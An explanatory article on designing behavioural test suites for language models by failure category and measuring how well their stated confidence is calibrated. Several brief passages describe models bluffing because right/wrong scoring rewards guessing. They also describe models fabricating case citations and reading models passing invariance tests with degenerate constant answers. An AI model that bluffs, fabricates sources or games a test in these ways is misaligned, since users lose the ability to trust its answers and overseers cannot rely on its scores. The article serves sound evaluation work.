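# Testing language models by failure category and measuring the calibration of their confidence

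## What a behavioural test suite is and why it should record confidence

A behavioural test suite for a language model is a collection of short questions with known answers, grouped by the kind of mistake they tend to expose. One group might ask for letter counts, another for long multiplications, and another for references to published work. The tester looks only at what the model writes, not at its internal workings, and reports a result for each group as well as a total. Most test sets record only whether each answer is right. A suite that also records how confident the model was can show in which groups its confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right.

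### Tokens, reasoning, tools and cutoffs

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. A chatbot writes its replies this way. Developers set the probabilities by training the model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

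A language model receives text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Capitals and spaces can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. Each token reaches the model as a number from a fixed list, and the number doesn't show which letters the token contains.

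Most recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are also tokens, and the provider often hides them from the user. (OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses "reasoning mode" for something else, the choice between a standard and a more expensive "pro" way of running a model.) Testers cannot always switch the steps off. OpenAI's guide for developers notes that GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, rejects any request for no reasoning. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the manual for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several models that always reason from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The manual also warns that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models sometimes use no reasoning tokens on a question that looks easy, even at a high setting. To find out whether a model reasoned, a tester has to check the number of reasoning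 tokens for each answer.

A tool is an outside program that the model can call while it works, such as the web search and code execution that Anthropic's *Models overview* describes. With code execution, a model can multiply two large numbers by writing a line of code and copying the result. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer without any tools.

Training data also have a knowledge cutoff, the date after which they contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model that the company released on 1 September, so the model was already at least two months out of date. In *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, Anthropic warns that its models may lack accurate information about anything after the cutoff.

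### Judging a model by what it writes

Researchers usually study the reasoning of language models from the outside because the models are still largely black boxes, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026). This resembles software testing in which an engineer gives a program a chosen input and checks the output without reading the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language software with a method named CheckList. It works on any model that accepts questions, including commercial ones whose internals are secret.

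A wrong answer on a behavioural test shows that the model erred, but not why. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested twelve models in eleven languages on problems built on eight underlying structures, with the numbers changed, and used an automatic classifier to label the reason for each failure. The label "Compositional Collapse" was the most frequent for all twelve models, but the paper attributes this mostly to the classifier. It is safer to set the category by what the question tests, before the model answers. A question that asks for a letter count tests counting however the model goes wrong, and the explanation for the error remains a hypothesis that further questions can test.

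Song and colleagues also distinguish between models that fail a task outright and models that do adequately but fail when someone rewords the question slightly. A tester who asks one question once cannot distinguish the second kind of failure from competence.

### Five failure categories

Five kinds of task make good material for such a suite, because in each there is a specific reason to expect errors.

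| Category | Sample question | Right answer | Why models tend to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many times does the letter s occur in "possessiveness"? | 6 | The model reads tokens, which do not display their letters. |
| Arithmetic | What is 4,738 × 6,927? | 32,820,126 | Carries from one column change the next, so one slip spreads. |
| Recency | Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis? | Yes, in November 2026 | Training stops at a date and the world goes on. |
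| Reversal | Pauline Koch was the mother of which physicist? | Albert Einstein | Models learn a fact in the direction in which texts state it, here from the son to the mother. |
| Citation | Cite a court decision on a tenant's right to withhold rent. | Any real decision on that point | A plausible reference is easy to write, whether or not the case exists. |

Song and colleagues class counting, basic arithmetic and reversal as fundamental failures, meaning failures that come from how developers build and train the models and that turn up across many uses. In the arithmetic findings they collect, models have tended to get the middle digits of a product wrong, where many partial products and carries meet, which fits the explanation in the table. But some have also got the first digit right and the last one wrong, a pattern that a program carrying out long multiplication would not produce. The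 last digit is the easiest to work out. In the sample, it must be 6 because 8 × 7 = 56.

The survey reports that the reversal failure occurs in GPT-type models, which learn to predict text from left to right, but not in BERT, an older model that learns from the words on both sides of a gap. This contrast supports the idea that the direction of training causes the failure. Much of this evidence comes from models that are now two or three years old, though, so testers need to check whether a current model makes the expected error.

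Recency and citation errors are failures of knowledge more than of reasoning. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how a correct answer can become outdated. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, and a day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model with a June 2026 cutoff and no search tool will probably answer that the problem is open, and may well do so with high confidence, since nearly everything in its training data agrees. A citation has a rigid format of names, title, source and year, which a model can fill in fluently even when no such source exists. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists fabricated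 case citations among the known risks of using language models in law.

### What one accuracy figure can hide

Suppose two models take the same suite of 420 questions. The numbers are invented.

| Category | Questions | Model A, right | Model B, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100 | 97 | 91 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| Recency | 100 | 95 | 91 |
| Citation | 100 | 94 | 92 |
| Reversal | 20 | 1 | 18 |
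| All | 420 | 383 (91%) | 383 (91%) |

Both models score 91%, but Model B is a little unreliable in every category, while Model A is better in four and nearly useless in the fifth, reversal. The overall score hides this because reversal makes up less than 5% of the questions. If there were 100 reversal questions and the success rates stayed the same, Model A would drop to 77% and Model B would stay at 91%. The overall score depends on the mix of questions, which the designer may have chosen without much thought.

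Real results also differ by category. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 elementary questions, some with images. The questions came in groups of four close variants. To pass a group on the strictest measure, a model had to answer each variant correctly four times, which meant sixteen correct answers in a row. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen passed 69% of the groups overall, with 93% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures and 48% on reading images.

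The strongest models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, and Rubinstein's own computer checks of all 175,187 files finished without an error. The five categories mark uneven reliability, not a general weakness at mathematics. The five best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues answered 96% to 98% of the elementary questions correctly on a single try, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the sixteen-in-a-row measure.

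Those figures somewhat overstate everyday failure, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in earlier trials. Errors in reading an image made up 73% of the wrong answers, so models failed less often on plain text than the totals suggest. They failed on text much more often when they did little reasoning. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score on mathematics and procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 44.7% overall at high effort and 8.0% with no reasoning tokens. Failures in the five categories often appear only when tools are off and reasoning is short, or when the input is long, such as a number with many digits or a paragraph instead of a word.

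### Confidence and calibration

A user who meets one of these rare errors needs some way to recognise it. Kelly and colleagues had another model check whether each wrong answer expressed doubt. Claude models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's models in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. These figures don't establish which models give the best warning, as the researchers acknowledge, because the correct answers were not labelled for doubt. If a model hedged on 39% of its right answers as well as 39% of its wrong ones, its hedging would not help a user tell them apart. A tester therefore has to record confidence for every answer, right or wrong.

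Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to one particular answer being correct. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. One that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but not much use. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Its score penalises the distance between confidence and outcome, and five of the models did worse on it than someone who guesses at random among the four options and always states 25%. The researchers also stress that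 the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding is weak because the two models have the same score to three decimal places.

The harm an error does depends on the confidence stated with it. A wrong answer given at 55% confidence is consistent with good calibration, since 45 of every 100 such answers should be wrong. The user sees that the model is unsure, checks the answer and loses a few minutes. At 99% confidence, only one answer in a hundred should be wrong, so the user has little reason to check, and the error carries over into whatever they use the answer for.

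Suppose a paralegal asks a model for twenty case references and two of them do not exist. If the model assigns 55% confidence to four references, including the two false ones, and 99% to the rest, the paralegal can catch both errors by looking up those four. Another model with the same accuracy assigns 99% to all twenty, so the paralegal must look up every reference or risk citing two nonexistent cases in a filing. A model that assigns 55% to references that are nearly all correct also wastes the user's time on unnecessary checks.

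In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that users overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations increase users' trust even when the added length doesn't make the answers more accurate.

Tests may be part of the reason models bluff. Hu and colleagues argue that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. Under such a score, "I don't know" and a failed bluff both earn nothing, but a bluff occasionally succeeds, so bluffing scores better on average. A developer who tunes a model to that score will get a model that bluffs. If the suite also records confidence, a tester can count a wrong answer given at 99% confidence as worse than one given at 55%.

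## Designing the test items for one kind of failure

A test item is most informative when a wrong answer has one likely cause. School word problems often don't meet this condition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 published test sets, discusses GSM8K, whose problems require reading, logic and calculation, so a wrong total could come from any of the three. The review suggests asking the model for an expression, such as 3 × (12 − 4), and leaving the calculation to the scoring program, which removes one possible cause.

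### The procedure

The running example here is long addition, and the suspected cause of failure is carrying.

1. State the suspected cause and what would count against it. If models err just as often on sums without carries, carrying is not the problem.
2. Choose one difficulty setting, here the number of digits. Some generators offer many settings (one for algebra problems has nine), but only one should vary within a test.
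3. Hold everything else fixed, including the wording and the way of writing numbers. If longer numbers came with longer instructions, either could explain a drop in accuracy.
4. Write a generator, a short program that fills a template such as "What is A + B?" with random numbers. Record its seed, the starting value that makes it produce the same items again.
5. Compute the answer key by program. For facts, record a source and the date on which it gave that answer.
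6. Add matched controls. The sum 3,586 + 2,134 = 5,720 needs two carries. With the digits of the second number rearranged, 3,586 + 4,312 = 7,898 needs none.
7. Fix the prompt and the answer format. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, had models put the answer after their working, on a line beginning "FINAL:".
8. Pilot a few dozen items on at least two models and read the answers by hand. Look for ambiguous questions, wrong keys, answers that the scoring program misreads, and levels at which every model gets everything right or everything wrong.
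9. Freeze the items, key, prompt, model settings and scoring rules before the main run. A tester who adjusts them afterwards can easily drift towards the result they expected.

Four-digit sums are easy for strong models, so real items would need far more digits. If a model gets 70% of forty-digit sums with carries right and 95% of the matched controls without carries, carrying probably causes most of the errors. If it gets 70% of both, the length of the numbers is a more likely cause. Both versions contain the same digits, so smaller digits can't explain a higher score on the controls. Matching the digits is harder in multiplication, because a product without carries needs small digits.

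A generator can also repeat one mistake hundreds of times. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found an example in the published CheckList items that test whether two questions mean the same thing. "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" have different meanings, but the answer key marked such pairs as duplicates. Checking a few items from each template by hand would catch this.

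### CheckList and its three test types

Building test items around named abilities draws heavily on the CheckList method of Ribeiro and colleagues. The tester draws a grid with abilities, such as handling negation, in the rows and three types of test in the columns, then tries to fill each cell with tests. The method dates from 2020, when models mostly did one job each, such as sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral, but all three types of test also work for a chat model.

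| Test type | The model passes if | CheckList example | Version for a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | its answer to a simple question matches the key | "The food is not poor" must not count as negative | "What is 3,586 + 2,134?" must give 5,720 |
| Invariance | its answer stays the same after an irrelevant change | Replace Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline | Turn the sum into a story about Ana's stamps, then rename her Ivan |
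| Directional expectation | its answer moves in the expected direction | Adding "You are lame" must not make a tweet more positive | Add 1 to the first number, and the total must rise by exactly 1 |

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, which helps when a key is hard to produce. But a model that gives the same wrong total for Ana and Ivan passes the invariance test, so checking the answers against a key is still useful if one exists. Chat models can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. The tester should first repeat the unchanged question to see how often that happens, and count only changes beyond that rate as failures.

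Directional tests can also apply to confidence. For example, putting "I used to think" before an opinion should not make a sentiment model more confident. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some of these tests were impossible to fail because their model's average confidence was already 97%, which left almost no room for it to rise.

The simple tests exposed failures that ordinary test data had not revealed. BERT, one of the models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, correctly judged 91.5% of the negated sentences in a standard set of film reviews, but it failed 84.8% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

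The researchers also studied whether the method helps testers. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many previously unknown bugs, although they already had their own tests for features such as negation. In a second study, 18 people with some training in the field each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. The third who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those given both the list and a tool for writing templates found 6.2.

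Most of the benefit seems to come from the list. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but people who used them found on average less than one extra bug each, and with six people in each group that difference could be chance. Still, the researchers observed that people without templates often tested the right ability but missed the bug because they tried too few variations.

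### Choosing the format and conditions

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but the options alone can reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge where guessing would score 10%. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question. Models that see the question may not use these clues, but a tester cannot rule out that they do.

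The alternative is to ask for a free answer and have a second model compare it with a reference answer. In the same study, this grading agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. It works only if the question has a single right answer, and the researchers had to discard more than half of the questions they converted from multiple choice. Free answers suit counts, sums and dates, which a program can compare without a second model. For citations, the tester has to look up each source the model cites, because any real and relevant source is acceptable.

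Templates produce many items that differ only in the chosen feature, but they cover only what the designer thought of. When the Microsoft team wrote their own tests, they came up with hashtags such as "#IHateYou", which the CheckList researchers had not considered. A small handwritten set can show whether a failure also occurs in natural wording.

Private items are less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check them. The evidence on how much secrecy helps is mixed. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model set-ups on public and private questions and found almost the same ranking on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. But this comparison might miss a boost that all the models shared on the public questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the generator with a sample of items and keep the seed for the scored items secret.

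Tools should be off when testing what a model can do by itself and on when testing how a product performs for its users. *GardenBench* (2026), a set of 102 tests in 11 groups, restricts web search for its groups on countries and birds, which test what a model already knows.

Reasoning effort matters as much. Low effort exposes more failures, while high effort is closer to how people use models for difficult work. The choice can also change which model looks better. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with output limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4%, against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B, but GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens with about 95%. On 3% to 19% of items, depending on the model and test set, a model answered correctly with fewer tokens and incorrectly with more, even after answers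 that hit the limit were excluded. A suite should therefore test at least two levels of effort and report the results separately.

### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Some replies contain no answer that the scoring program can find. The model may have reached its output limit before finishing, or answered in an unexpected format. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right and 10 wrong, and gives no readable answer to the other 20. Its score is 70% if the tester counts those 20 as wrong and 87.5% if the tester leaves them out. The next section covers refusals separately, because declining can be sensible when a model is unsure.

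The way a test scores unfinished answers can reverse a comparison. Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four models on 500 competition maths problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. GPT-OSS 20B led with 71% when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished. Which result to use depends on whether the tester wants to know how well a model does within the limit or how well it does when it finishes. Leaving out unfinished answers usually raises a model's score, because the problems it finishes tend to be easier. Using only the problems that every model finished makes the comparison fairer, but there may be few of them.

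The problem is worse when one condition produces more unfinished answers than another. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot in which 50% to 53% of answers hit the token limit when the model received extra context, compared with 38.6% when it did not. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% overall but 82.9% on finished answers. The researchers discarded the whole pilot. Unfinished answers can also become more common as problems get harder. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a generous limit of 32,768 tokens, and under 1% of answers reached it on a standard set of maths problems. On harder problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the four reasoning models reached it 7% to 11% of the time. If a tester counts these answers as wrong without saying so, running out of tokens looks like a lack of ability at the hardest levels.

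Format problems are easier to repair. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in solving linguistics puzzles, better answer extraction raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points and lowered no model's score. Strict formats can also put weaker models at a disadvantage. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that on a general knowledge test, 12.4% of answers from the smallest model tested were unreadable, compared with 5.4% from the largest. Most of these answers were unfinished, and the paper recommends setting the length limit high enough that fewer than 5% of answers reach it.

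Testers should check their extraction program by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 replies and found that the program extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with 0.9% false positives. The paper leaves the unreadable replies out of its accuracy figures, on the grounds that they reflect real faults in the models, such as endless repetition. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong. The choice makes little difference when it affects only 1.3% of replies, but it would matter in a suite where a fifth of the answers are missing.

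Regrading can skew a comparison if it covers more of one model's answers than another's. Yang and Hou compared Qwen and DeepSeek models on 150 maths problems. Their scoring program put DeepSeek 7.89 points behind. After three AI judges reviewed suspected scoring errors, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead. But the judges had reviewed 93% of the DeepSeek answers that the program had not accepted and only 31% of Qwen's, so the reversal does not establish which was better. A tester who rechecks answers should recheck the same share for every model, including some that the program marked right.

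The safest course is to repair format errors the same way for every model, raise the limit and rerun unfinished items, then report the score both ways, along with the share of missing answers at each difficulty level.

### How a suite wears out

Even a well-designed test suite becomes less useful as models learn from material that resembles it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways an answer can reach a model.

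| Route | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The item is in the training data | A letter count that became famous online, such as the one for "strawberry" | Keeping items private |
| The item's source is in the training data | A legal reasoning question that follows a published case | Questions that combine several sources |
| The outcome predates the cutoff | A forecasting question about an election, put to a newer model | Events after the model's cutoff |
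| The pattern is familiar | A new word problem with an old structure | Altering names and numbers and comparing scores |
| The model finds the answer during the test | A web search that turns up the answer key | Blocking the network and reading the transcripts |

Keeping items private closes only the first route. Exposure matters only if it lets the model succeed without the ability being tested. A reversal test, for example, requires that the model has already been exposed to the fact in one direction. For familiar patterns, Angulo and colleagues advise testers to choose how to alter the items before scoring, and to report results on both the original and altered versions. A gap between the two that is larger than chance would explain suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model relies on the familiar form.

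Developers can also make a test suite less useful without copying any of it. Each time they keep a change because it raised the score, the model becomes a little better suited to those questions. Bean and colleagues compare this to reusing the same practice exam until its scores no longer predict scores on the real one.

Easy levels also stop separating strong models from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test set saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest seen and too close together to tell apart reliably. Of the 60 sets examined, 29 were saturated. Older sets were more likely to be saturated, and sets that experts had selected or written were less likely. Private sets showed little advantage, but that finding is weak because only four of the 60 were private.

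A difficulty setting lets the designer add digits when the current levels become too easy. A few easy items should stay in the suite, since a model that suddenly fails them has probably misunderstood the instructions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are also more likely to appear word for word in training data, which is another reason to base comparisons on the harder levels.

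### What happens when developers train on the tests

The natural response to a failure is to train the model on similar examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested how far the gains from this training generalize. They trained BERT models on part of the CheckList data and tested them on new items of the same kinds, on kinds they had left out of training, and on whole abilities they had left out, such as negation. They also left out each of the three test types in turn.

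The table shows results for models trained first on the ordinary task and then on a mixture of ordinary and CheckList data. Each score, out of 100, combines the pass rate on the tests with performance on ordinary data, and a low value in either lowers the score sharply.

| | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on tests | 73 | 75 | 68 |
| Same kinds of test | 94 | 94 | 90 |
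| One kind left out | 90 | 79 | 68 |
| Whole ability left out | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Test type left out | 72 | 75 | 63 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on the kinds of test the models had trained on. Much of this gain carried over to new kinds of test in sentiment analysis, a little in duplicate-question detection, and almost none in reading comprehension. The sentiment result may be partly a special case, because the ordinary reviews were labelled only positive or negative. The tests therefore also taught the models to recognise neutral text, which would help on many kinds of test.

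Training on CheckList data alone did more damage, cutting the reading model's share of exact answers on ordinary questions from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some reading models passed the invariance tests by always giving the first word, a full stop or nothing, since an answer that never changes cannot fail such a test. They still scored almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests.

Test items can look nearly identical but have opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns can learn to give the same answer for both. Matched controls expose this shortcut, unless the developer has also trained the model on them.

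Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests. BERT is far smaller than current chat models, so the effects they found may not be the same size in those models, but their method still applies. To find out whether a repair is general, a tester should hold back whole kinds of question, not just new items from templates the developer has seen.

### Judging someone else's suite

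These questions draw on the recommendations of Bean and colleagues, who do not expect any test set to meet every recommendation but ask its designers to explain any it does not meet.

- Does each group of items name a suspected cause, and could the results have counted against it?
- Do the matched controls differ in one feature only? Compare a few pairs.
- Can you reproduce the answer key? Recompute ten answers, or look up ten facts and check the dates.
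- If the items are multiple choice, how well can a model do from the options alone?
- Did someone check the scoring program by hand, and on how many replies?
- How many answers were unreadable for each model and difficulty level, and what is the score with and without them?
- Which tools, reasoning effort and output limit did the models have, and did anyone confirm this from the transcripts?
- Do scores hold up when names, numbers or wording change?
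- Are the best models already close to the maximum?
- Do the results come with a margin of error? Only 16% of the test sets in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Has the developer trained on these tests or similar ones, and which kinds of question did the testers hold back?

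## Getting a confidence figure for each answer

There are five common ways to get a confidence figure for each answer. They differ in cost, the access to the model they need and what they measure, so a tester should choose one before the main run and use it the same way for every category.

### Five methods

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a probability | Text only | 1, or 2 if asked separately |
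| Token probability | Reads the probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Probability of "true" | Shows the model its answer and reads the probability that it replies "true" | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Sampling agreement | Repeats the question and counts matching answers | Text only | About 10 |
| Abstention under a penalty | Announces what a wrong answer costs and sees whether the model answers | Text only | 1 per penalty |

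To get a stated confidence on a question such as "Which physicist was Pauline Koch's son?", the tester adds a line like "Give your best guess, then the probability from 0 to 100 that it is right." This works with any chatbot and uses only a few extra tokens. In a variant, the model answers in its own words and a second model judges how much doubt the wording expresses, through words like "probably". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found that judging the wording worked better than using either stated numbers or token probability. Part of the advantage among small models was accidental, because they often failed to follow the instructions and the judge rated those replies, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

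Testers can calculate confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, without asking the model another question, if the service provides those probabilities. If the model gives "Albert" a probability of 0.50 and then "Einstein" 0.98, the product, 0.49, is the probability of writing exactly this name. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so testers usually take the geometric mean instead. For two tokens, this is the square root of the product, here 0.70. The near-certain surname raises this figure, although it adds almost nothing to the chance that the answer is right.

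To get the probability of "true", often written P(True), the tester shows the model the question with its answer, asks "Is this answer (A) true or (B) false?" and reads the probability the model assigns to the letter A. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked once with "true" as option A and once with it as option B, then averaged the two probabilities of "true" to cancel any bias toward one letter. Moon treats the average as a raw score that needs recalibrating on answers already marked right or wrong. If answers that score 0.9 turn out to be right 60% of the time, the tester should read 0.9 as 60%.

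To measure sampling agreement, the tester asks the same question ten times in separate conversations, with random sampling switched on. If seven replies name Einstein, the confidence in that answer is 70%. The method takes ten times as much computation as a single run, and it cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Some published figures for it are better than a tester can expect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that ten samples from Google's small Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but it counted how many samples matched the answer key, not how many matched one another.

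Allowing a model to decline a question, and penalizing wrong answers, shows whether it chooses to answer but doesn't give a confidence figure. If the model answers when the rule requires 50% confidence and declines when the rule requires 75%, its confidence should be between the two. This holds only if the model follows the rule, and many models don't.

### How the methods developed

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and a way to estimate whether a model knows an answer before it gives one. Lin and colleagues trained a model that year to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence figures chat models gave when asked were better calibrated than the probabilities underlying their answers. Xiong and colleagues found the same year that stated figures tended to be too high and that agreement among sampled answers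 worked better.

Later work has made these rankings less certain, and studies disagree even about the effect of the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that this training worsened calibration in all six models they tested, but Tao and colleagues found that it improved calibration. Both teams tested models from the Qwen3 family, so the models alone cannot explain the disagreement. Tao and colleagues had each model reason briefly and then rate the answer it chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allowed no reasoning and collected a confidence figure for each of the four options.

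Researchers have also begun to train models to state better confidence figures. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a point for a right answer and subtracted the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer at 95% confidence therefore loses about 0.90, while one at 10% loses 0.01.

### Choices that change the figure

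**Before or after the answer.** Calibration concerns a particular answer, so the tester should ask for the confidence figure after the model has answered. A figure that the model gives earlier is about the question, since there is no answer yet. If the model gives both in one reply, the answer should come first.

**Who appears to have given the answer.** Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question with one option filled in as the answer, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. The models gave higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

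The researchers call this ownership bias and recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This improved calibration, but the multiple-choice test favours the remedy. The models rated every option in turn, and three of the four are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. The improvement on free-answer questions was usually smaller. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. For a model that is already underconfident, the remedy could make calibration worse.

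**The text before the answer.** An answer's token probability depends on all the text that comes before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much this matters in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kim and Kang tested each model on four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 items each. Every model gave an answer and a stated probability. The researchers kept both fixed and measured the answer's token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

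The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the full prompt, probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word reply improbable even when the word is right.

| | Gap between stated and token confidence, bare question | Change in the gap with the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.304 | 0.287 |
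| Telling right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.145 | 0.189 |

The change was therefore about as large as the gap that such comparisons are meant to measure. After the bare question, stated confidence was on average better than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, but after the full prompt it was worse. On each of the two measures, the better method clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, even when these asked only for a short answer and didn't mention confidence.

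The effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, and in that case the winner on the second measure never switched. Kim and Kang did not test reasoning modes, where the intermediate steps may already contain the answer and push its token probability towards 1. They advise reading token probability in the prompt that produced the answer and publishing that prompt in full.

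A tester can ask for one confidence figure for the model's answer or a separate figure for each option. If the tester asks about each option separately, the figures need not add up to 100%. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the total for four options averaged between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Asking for all four probabilities in a single reply, and telling the model that they must total 100%, makes it divide its confidence among the options. Free answers have no fixed list of options, so one number is the practical choice.

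If a model states its confidence in words, the tester has to choose how to convert them into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly, so that "somewhat high" became 0.67 and "high" became 0.83. On this scale, a model that uses "high" for answers that are right 95% of the time would look underconfident. Asking for a percentage avoids the conversion, though a percentage is less precise than it looks.

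Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the question sets, they gave a correct answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The form of an answer could therefore affect these models' confidence more than whether it was correct. A tester should have the model rate its answer exactly as written, not a tidied version.

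### Why stated figures cluster at a few values

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values when sorting short texts into positive and negative, and stated exactly 95% for more than half of the texts. Cacioli found near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's answers to 1,000 trivia questions, though the model got 57% of the questions right.

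One cause is that the model produces a confidence figure as it does any other text, by writing a likely continuation. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate the way people express confidence, and people favour round, high numbers. Later training can strengthen this tendency, because the automatic raters used in it often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not they are right.

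Printing a single number also hides information. Suppose that on one question a model gives 60% probability to writing "95", 30% to "90" and 10% to "60", while on another it gives 60% to "95" and 40% to "50". If it always writes the most likely number, it prints 95 both times, but the weighted averages are 90 and 77. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this kind of weighting ranked answers better than the printed numbers did, with no extra computation. It requires access to token probabilities.

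Reasoning models' stated confidence still clusters at high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses per question from three small open reasoning models on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and high values dominated even among wrong answers.

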